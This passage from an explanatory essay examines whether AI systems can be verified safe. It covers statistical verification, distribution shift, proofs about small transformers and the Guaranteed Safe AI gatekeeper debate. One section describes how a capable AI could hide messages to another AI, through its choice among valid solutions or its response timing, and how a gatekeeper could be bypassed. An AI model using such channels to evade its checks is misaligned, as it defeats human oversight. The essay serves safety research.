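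For three networks with 5 to 15 million parameters, this took an average of 6 to 18 minutes. Hashemi and colleagues call the altered images adversarial examples, but they sample them at random. The guarantee therefore covers nearly all random alterations and may not cover the one an attacker would choose.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents the current version of NNV. Tumlin and colleagues used it to check three properties of a small object detector, with 9,230 samples per property for 99.9% coverage at 99.9% confidence. Each check took about two minutes, and NNV reported that all three properties hold. Tumlin and colleagues warn that the output set NNV computes in this statistical mode may omit some possible outputs, and that even one statistical step makes the result of a whole analysis probabilistic.

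A property can "hold" in this mode even when a counterexample exists, if random sampling rarely produces one. A developer who reads only the verdict may easily mistake it for a proof.

When the weights change, engineers can repeat the two-minute check, which is often less work than transferring a proof. The check is quick because it uses random alterations of an image, which a computer can generate in any quantity, unlike new photographs of real streets with the true distances.

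### When the conditions change

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers collected their data and those in which the system operates. One measure of its size is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old conditions P and the new conditions Q give to the same event:

d(P, Q) = max over all events E of |P(E) − Q(E)|.

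A failure of the network is one such event, so

Q(failure) ≤ P(failure) + d(P, Q).

If the old bound is 0.001 and the distance is 0.01, the new bound is 0.011, eleven times as high. The network may fail that often. Suppose 99% of the images in a new city are like those in the old one and 1% show a tram, which the network has never seen and always misses. If its failure rate in the old city was 0.001, its rate in the new one is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01, or about 0.011.

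The 3,000 tests lose most of their value in the new city. About 270 failure-free tests there would establish the same bound of 0.011 with the same confidence, without any assumption about how the cities differ.

Engineers also seldom know the distance. To calculate it, they would need a model of how probable every image is in each city, which is at least as hard to obtain as a definition of all images that show a pedestrian. Comparing photographs from the two cities isn't enough, because no photograph will appear in both collections even if the cities are practically identical.

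The same problem limits testing in a simulator. A simulator could supply three billion tests, but if its images differ from real ones by a total variation distance of 0.01, the bound for real streets can't fall below 0.01, however many tests the network passes. Bensalem and colleagues warn that photo-realistic images can still differ from real ones in ways that matter for this bound.

Sometimes a limit on ratios is easier to justify. If no kind of input is more than three times as common in the new conditions as in the old, the failure rate can at most triple, from 0.001 to 0.003. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) lets engineers choose a class of possible ratios in advance and gives a guarantee for every shift in that class whose ratio stays below a fixed limit. But no finite limit covers the trams, because the old city had none.

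Another approach is to give some of the old data less weight. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) showed how much coverage conformal prediction can lose when the data aren't exchangeable. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) writes the result as

coverage ≥ 1 − ε − Σ wᵢ d(Z, Zⁱ).

Z is the list of old cases followed by the new one, Zⁱ is the same list with the i-th case and the new one swapped, and wᵢ is case i's share of the total weight. If the data are exchangeable, swapping makes no difference, so every distance is zero and there is no loss. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) suggests giving more weight to recent data. Suppose last year's cases have half the total weight and a distance of 0.04 each, and this year's have a distance of zero. A target of 99% then guarantees only 97%. Reducing last year's share of the weight to a tenth raises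 the guarantee to 98.6%. However, engineers have to choose the weights without knowing the distances.

Total variation can also be large when the inputs have barely changed. If a new camera makes every image very slightly brighter, the sets of old and new images may not overlap, and the distance can be as high as 1. Recent studies therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, so a slight brightening produces only a small distance.

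*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses the Wasserstein distance to bound the loss of coverage, separating changes in the inputs from changes in the right answers. It also introduces a training method that reduced the measured loss to 3.2 percentage points across six data sets, with predictions 37% narrower on average than those of a method that prepares for the worst case. This is useful for forecasting but not for safety, because at a coverage target of 99.9%, a loss of that size would raise the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 30.

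*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) also bounds the loss, and aims to do so with unlabelled data from the new conditions. Engineers would then not have to measure the true distance for every image in a new city. However, they can't tell from unlabelled images whether the right answer for the same image has changed, for instance because a new lens makes obstacles look farther away. A bound has to allow for such changes or assume there are none.

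### Attackers and new controllers

None of these bounds helps against an attacker who chooses the inputs. If 1 image in 1,000 makes a network fail, an attacker who finds one such image can present it every time, and the failure rate becomes 100%. The original estimate applies only to images drawn at random from D. Smoothing does protect g against an attacker, because its certificate covers every change within the radius, but it doesn't protect against larger changes.

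Replacing a controller can also cause a shift, even if the car and the streets stay the same. If the new controller steers closer to the kerb, the camera produces images that were rare under the old one. Recordings made with the old controller are then a poor test of the perception network, even though the network is unchanged.

### Don't formal proofs rest on measurements too?

One argument for statistical evidence is that proofs about physical systems also depend on data. The braking rule, for example, assumes a braking rate that somebody had to measure on a limited number of roads. Bensalem and colleagues think the environment is too uncertain for guarantees with no probability of failure to be feasible in practice. They aim instead to guarantee, with confidence 1 − δ, that the error rate is at most ε. The guarantee would cover a network together with a monitor that accepts an answer only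 if the network's behaviour resembles past correct behaviour. They have not yet worked out how to combine the separate parts of that guarantee.

The objection is correct but incomplete. No theorem can show that a road isn't icy, but for someone who wants to reuse the result, relying on a measured braking rate is very different from relying on a sampled distribution.

Engineers can measure the braking rate of each new vehicle, and the rule needs only a lower limit on it. But a failure rate depends on how often each kind of image occurs. Engineers can't list all those frequencies, and they don't know in advance which changes would be harmless.

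As long as the brakes achieve that rate, the theorem holds for any number of decisions, even if an attacker chooses the commands. The failure bound from 3,000 tests, however, gives no guarantee over a thousand decisions.

A proof can also treat other uncertain quantities as ranges, and NNV can do this for a network's weights in its non-statistical mode. In a test with 100 images of handwritten digits, Tumlin and colleagues let all the weights in one layer vary by 0.2% of the layer's range, which corresponds to the rounding error of 8-bit storage. For 69 of the images, NNV proved that the classification stays correct for every combination of weights within those limits. These proofs apply to any network within the limits, regardless of how probable that network is.

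These advantages disappear when the only evidence that the car's distance readings are accurate is a sample of images. The claim that the car is safe then depends on the same frequencies as any other statistical claim, and engineers have to check the readings' accuracy again in each new city.

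## Could language models and general AI systems be proved safe?

Random tests work on a network of any size, including the large language models that chatbots use to generate text. But they give no protection against people who choose the inputs, as a chatbot's users do when they write prompts.

A proof could cover every prompt. Some researchers have tried to prove properties of a model's weights. Others instead try to prove that each of the model's proposals is safe before anyone acts on it.

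### Proofs about the weights of a transformer

Current language models are transformers, networks that relate every word in a text to the words before it. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about". Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. He also says that a proof that treats floating-point numbers as real numbers would be irrelevant to such a model. This is fair for language models because they usually run on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and at that precision the limit on rounding error was already useless for one sum of 1,000 products. The
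 claim is too strong for a small network whose best score leads by a wide margin.

Steve Omohundro, a leading advocate of proofs for AI safety, accepts that size is an obstacle. In the discussion under Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), he agrees that computing bounds through a transformer isn't likely to be practical.

Researchers have proved more about very small transformers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proves lower limits on the accuracy of one-layer transformers trained to find the largest number in a short list. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but it is also the longest proof.

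Gross and colleagues shortened the proof using mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what procedure a network's weights carry out. Roughly, these networks give the most attention to the largest number in a list and copy it to the output. Once a calculation shows that a larger number always gets much more attention than a smaller one, the proof can cover many lists at once. They tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs tended to give weaker bounds on accuracy, but the bounds weakened less when the strategy was based on a more faithful account of the network. Wherever they had no explanation for part of the calculation, they had to assume the worst case, and these worst cases added up from one step to the next.

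They applied their proof strategies to networks trained from 151 random starts. Each network needed its own calculation, but nobody had to devise a new proof. Unlike templates and stored conflicts, an explanation of a network's procedure can be reused even after full retraining, if the new network has learned the same procedure.

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later tested how often this happens in small networks that had learned the multiplication table of a finite group. They turned their explanation of the networks into a proof that took about 30% of the time needed to try every input. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, and less for the rest.

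A language model is far outside this range. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 pieces, so nobody can try them all. A short proof would need an explanation of nearly everything the network does, and interpretability research has explained only parts of such models. The proof would also need an exactly defined property, and "never gives harmful advice" has no exact definition, unlike accuracy at finding the largest number.

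### A gatekeeper between the model and the world

Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark proposed a different approach in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). The AI may run any computation, but it has to deliver both a solution and a proof that the solution meets a formal specification. A small program, the gatekeeper, checks the proof and blocks the solution if the proof is invalid. Omohundro argues that proofs are necessary because powerful AI systems are likely to find and exploit every weakness, so a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe.

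If the solution is a computer program, the specification can refer to its inputs and outputs alone. If the AI controls something physical, the proof also has to say what its actions will cause. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, therefore describe three components:

- A world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the outside world.
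- A safety specification, which defines what is acceptable in that world.
- A verifier, which checks the AI's output against the specification and may establish a limit on the probability of a violation.

Suppose a language model plans the cooling of a server room that must stay below 50 degrees. The world model contains only an upper bound on warming, which is 2 degrees an hour while the cooling is off. If the room is at 40 degrees, a plan to switch off the cooling for four hours is provably safe, because the temperature can't exceed 48. A plan to switch it off for six hours can't be proved safe, because the bound allows the room to reach 52, even if it would actually reach only 45.

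The world model only has to include everything that could really happen, which Ammann calls a sound overapproximation. It doesn't have to predict the exact temperature, and the starting temperature needn't be exact either. If the thermometer may be off by 1 degree, the temperature under the four-hour plan can reach 49 degrees at most, so the plan is still safe.

The proof contains nothing about the language model, so the operator can replace it with any other. Ammann lists this among the approach's economic advantages, since developers can spread the cost of a world model and a specification over many AI models. As with the braking rule, the guarantee depends on the environment. If someone leaves a door open and the room warms by 4 degrees an hour, it reaches 56 degrees under the same plan.

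To catch such errors, supporters would add a monitor like the one that checks whether a car brakes as its equations predict. After an hour, it would measure 44 degrees in the room, above the predicted maximum of 42, and hand control to a simpler backup. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless somebody has verified it again. Ammann points to the black-box Simplex architecture, which protected the simulated F-16s. Each of its checks only has to show that the backup could still take over a couple of steps later.

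### What the critics dispute

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), the most detailed critique, objects that proofs apply to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world (quoted by Ammann). Dickson's example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had verified its software against certain kinds of bug, but they had proved nothing about the landing itself or the effects of a transistor failure.

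Ammann replies that a simplified model can still be sound. This is logically correct, and every proof about a braking car relies on it. The disagreement is about whether people can find limits that are both true and narrow enough to permit useful actions. They probably can for the server room. A street is much harder, because a model in which any pedestrian might step out at any moment would rule out driving at normal speed, and a model that excludes this possibility would be false.

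Ammann claims less than many critics assume. She recommends the approach for fields that scientists understand well and that don't depend on individual behavior, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She doesn't expect it to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify formally. She also limits it to AI systems that can't discover new physical principles by computation alone. A more capable system might find an effect that the world model leaves out, and cause harm through a plan that has a valid proof.

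The two sides therefore largely agree about chatbots. One commenter under Ammann's post asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used such AI only for tasks with a formal check. Ammann's answer to such concerns is that many narrow applications could together cover a wide area. Nobody in the discussion estimates the fraction, although the value of the whole approach depends on it.

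**Harmful DNA.** Tegmark and Omohundro suggested that DNA synthesis machines should come with proofs that they can't make dangerous sequences. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving each sequence safe for humans, and estimated that this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answers that they never proposed that. Under their proposal, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else.

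This turns an undefined set, "all harmful sequences", into an exact one. The proof about the machine can also hold for any list, so the board could add a sequence without anyone verifying the machine again. However, the board still has to make the biological judgement, and a useful new sequence stays blocked until it does.

Ammann defends a more ambitious version. To show that a virus can't infect people, she suggests modelling each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of a human cell, to check whether any could help it enter. She says this is too hard at present and would also block some useful gene therapies. Even if it worked, it would cover only one route to harm, because a sequence that codes for a poison needn't enter a cell this way.

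Dickson writes that supporters want to guarantee failure rates of 0% for complex systems in the physical world. Agustin Martinez Suñe calls that description inaccurate, because the approach doesn't rely on a failure rate of zero and the specification can include probabilities. A verifier might prove, for example, that a room has at most a 1% chance of overheating. This answers Dickson's complaint, but the proof then depends on the probabilities in the world model. Somebody has to justify those with data, and distribution shift makes that difficult.

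A very capable AI could hide a message, such as instructions to another AI, in a solution that passes the check. If a task has 1,024 acceptable solutions, the choice among them can carry 10 bits of information. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or refuse, so each answer carries at most one bit. Finding a number's prime factors, listed in ascending order, has only one correct answer, but writing a program doesn't, because countless programs do the same job. A commenter added that the time the AI takes to answer could carry information too.

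Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. This is reasonable for software, and the tool Vehicle already ties its proofs to a fingerprint of the network file. But a fingerprint can't show that a valve closes or that a brake achieves 5 m/s², so someone still has to inspect each machine's physical parts.

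**Ways around the gatekeeper.** A gatekeeper restricts an AI only if it controls every route to the outside world. Hatfield-Dodds notes that anyone can turn a question-answering AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out its answers. Omohundro doesn't deny this, but he would protect the infrastructure that an AI might attack, and he worries that even models small enough to run on a phone may soon be able to do harm. The proof would therefore be needed at every power station and DNA synthesizer, including those whose owners see no reason to install a gatekeeper.

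A critic who had attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, evidently Hatfield-Dodds, replied to Ammann that the programme was "vaporware" and that he wanted to see a demonstration. He also thought that a monitor would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This objection treats the guarantee as unconditional, an easy mistake given the word "guaranteed" in the programme's name. A proof holds only while its premises do, so it is sensible to check them during operation.

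Another commenter thought the word "vaporware" was unfair less than a year after the paper came out. The British research agency ARIA was funding projects that should test the approach, and its Safeguarded AI programme was paying researchers to develop a language for world models that can express several kinds of uncertainty. The shields and the dose controller described earlier show that the basic design works for narrow tasks with known equations, but they are weak evidence that it would work for a general AI system.

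### Two arguments that it can't be done

Some critics go further and argue that mathematics rules out such proofs. Alfonseca and others used computability theory to argue that nobody can ensure that a sufficiently complex AI performs no unsafe action. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies catastrophic risks, notes that many popular summaries took this to mean that no complex AI system can be free of unintended consequences. If that were true, there would be little point in formal verification.

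Such arguments are based on Rice's theorem, which shows that no single method can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Suppose a checker could always decide whether a program never deletes a file. Any program p can be turned into a new program that runs p with file deletion disabled and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file exactly when p finishes, so the checker would reveal whether any given program ever finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this.

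The theorem doesn't rule out proving a property of a particular program. For example, a program that adds two numbers and prints the result never deletes a file, and the proof is short. Engineers can also choose to run only programs that come with a proof. A gatekeeper works this way. It rejects whatever it can't approve, including some safe proposals, which makes the system less useful but not less safe.

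The theorem also does not apply to a single pass through a network with fixed weights, which always finishes after a known number of steps. It becomes relevant for an agent that can run indefinitely and store unlimited data.

A safe program may not have a proof of its safety, however. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in the axioms of mathematics and delete a file if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is safe, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem those axioms can't prove it. Engineers have no reason to build such a program, but they should still design systems with a proof in mind because they can't count on finding one afterwards.

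Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the second impossibility argument in 2026. It concerns guardrails, the rules and filters that developers put around a language model. He argues that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will get past them.

This can't be true of every finite set of rules. A filter that refuses every prompt stops all the harmful ones, and the braking rule is a single inequality that stops every unsafe command from any controller. The argument is persuasive when the rules must separate harmful text from harmless text and still leave the model useful. Text has no exact definition of "unsafe" like the one behind the braking rule, so each new guardrail covers the kinds of harm its designers thought of. The result therefore supports Ammann's decision to leave out chatbots, but it doesn't count against a gatekeeper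 for a server room.

### Proofs written by AI

Even where a proof is possible, it has usually taken too much skilled work. Ammann expected AI to change this. Dickson agreed that AI would probably help prove theorems, but thought the harder work of modelling and specification would remain. Three projects from 2026 provide evidence about existing software.

Google DeepMind presented the largest, AlphaProof Code, on 10 November 2026. Its agents proved properties of the code behind Signal, a private messaging app. The account in Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, together with ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), gives the main steps:

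1. Agents described an Arm processor in Lean, including what each instruction does, how memory and system calls work, and how Linux runs a program.
2. Researchers and AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one.
3. Agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million to show that the compiled program behaves as specified.
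4. Agents audited the result and flagged 1% of the code for people to examine. Lean checked the proofs automatically.

The work took four weeks. To test the system, the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of Signal's code. According to ETV Bharat, AlphaProof Code produced a checked proof for each bug that the faulty version was insecure. Such a proof is better evidence of a flaw than a failure to prove the code secure, which could also mean that the search stopped too early.

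Press accounts differ about how much of Signal the proof covers. Tom's Hardware calls it a complete proof of the code that implements the app's encryption. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, says it covers individual parts of the protocol and not the rest of the mobile app. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, which gives the most precise description, the proof is about libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation, compiled for Linux on an Arm processor. It covers the step in which two people agree on their first keys (PQXDH) and the mechanism that keeps changing the keys during a conversation (the Triple Ratchet). The theorems concern secrecy, authentication and recovery after certain break-ins.

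The proof represents the basic cryptographic operations only as contracts and assumptions. It is therefore fair to call the chain from the specification down to the processor's instructions "complete" only for those two parts of the protocol.

The theorem is about one compiled file. ETV Bharat's headline includes WhatsApp, which uses the same protocol. If WhatsApp runs other code or a different build, the theorem doesn't cover it, and someone would have to prove that its program meets the same specification.

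Tom's Hardware compares the four weeks with twenty years for the seL4 kernel, but the twenty years are a team's combined person-years. UA.News reports that DeepMind didn't disclose what its project cost, and that earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation sped up the project. The saving is probably very large, though nobody outside DeepMind can calculate it.

Two other projects verify the kind of low-level cryptography that AlphaProof Code takes as given. Ho, Fournet and colleagues verified parts of SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026). Their tool translates code in the programming language Rust into a mathematical model in Lean, and AI agents write proofs about that model. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, which verified a library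 used in Signal without changing the code that runs.

| Project | What the theorems cover | Proof effort | What people supplied or have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Code | Two parts of Signal's protocol, in one compiled program | 6.5 million lines of Lean in four weeks | About 26,000 lines describing the specification and the machine; assumptions about basic cryptography |
| SymCrypt | 16,700 lines of Rust | 237,000 lines of Lean | Formal versions of cryptographic standards and special processor instructions, designed and reviewed by experts |
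| CryptoProver | A library used in Signal, without the versions that use special parallel instructions | 11.4 hours and $466.99 in fees for AI models | Contracts for the library's main functions, and a fixed set of definitions, arithmetic facts and axioms |

If CryptoProver's theorems match a contract that AlphaProof Code assumed, they could in principle replace that assumption. But CryptoProver's proofs are about source code and use a different verification system, so someone would first have to show that the two contracts mean the same thing and that the compiled code behaves like the source.

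### What becomes worth keeping

Engineers try hard to avoid redoing a proof that takes twenty person-years. If agents can redo one in days or weeks, the proof itself matters less, and the most valuable things to reuse are those that took human judgement, such as DeepMind's description of the Arm processor. That description contains nothing about Signal, so a team verifying medical device software on the same type of processor could start from it. Lean (2026) presents a similar description of x64 processors, called Kraken, also meant for many programs. An error in such a description would affect every proof that uses it, so the description deserves far more checking than any single proof.

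The specification needs the same care. With AlphaProof Code, a reader has to trust about 26,000 lines instead of 6.5 million, but that is still a lot to read. Lean can't check whether those lines describe what Signal's users need. For example, the theorems about recovery after a break-in don't protect someone whose attacker still has access to the phone.

These projects partly refute Dickson's prediction, since AI models also helped to write the specifications and the processor model. The projects had unusually good source material, because manufacturers publish manuals that define what each instruction does, and cryptographers publish exact standards. No such manual exists for a street or a human body. An AI can propose an environment model for either, but only measurements can show whether the model leaves something out. A wrong model also makes easily produced proofs more dangerous, because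 agents could quickly generate thousands of valid proofs that assume it is correct.

Using agents to write proofs also doesn't make a large network's weights much easier to verify. Agents can't divide a trained network into functions with separate jobs, as they could with Signal's code, and a language model may have no short proof. They might still help by first improving interpretability. Explanations of what parts of a network do could then shorten the proofs, as they did for Gross and colleagues.

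For now, agents are more useful for verifying the ordinary software around a language model, such as the program that limits which files and network connections it can use. As with a shield, a proof about that program can hold for every model that runs inside it. In the comments on Ammann's post, the critic who called the programme vaporware welcomed better software security but didn't consider it an AI safety agenda. Others replied that it would help contain untrusted models and stop attackers from stealing their weights. Both are real benefits, but even perfectly verified containment has to let the model's answers through to its users, and a proof of containment doesn't show that the advice in those answers is safe to follow.
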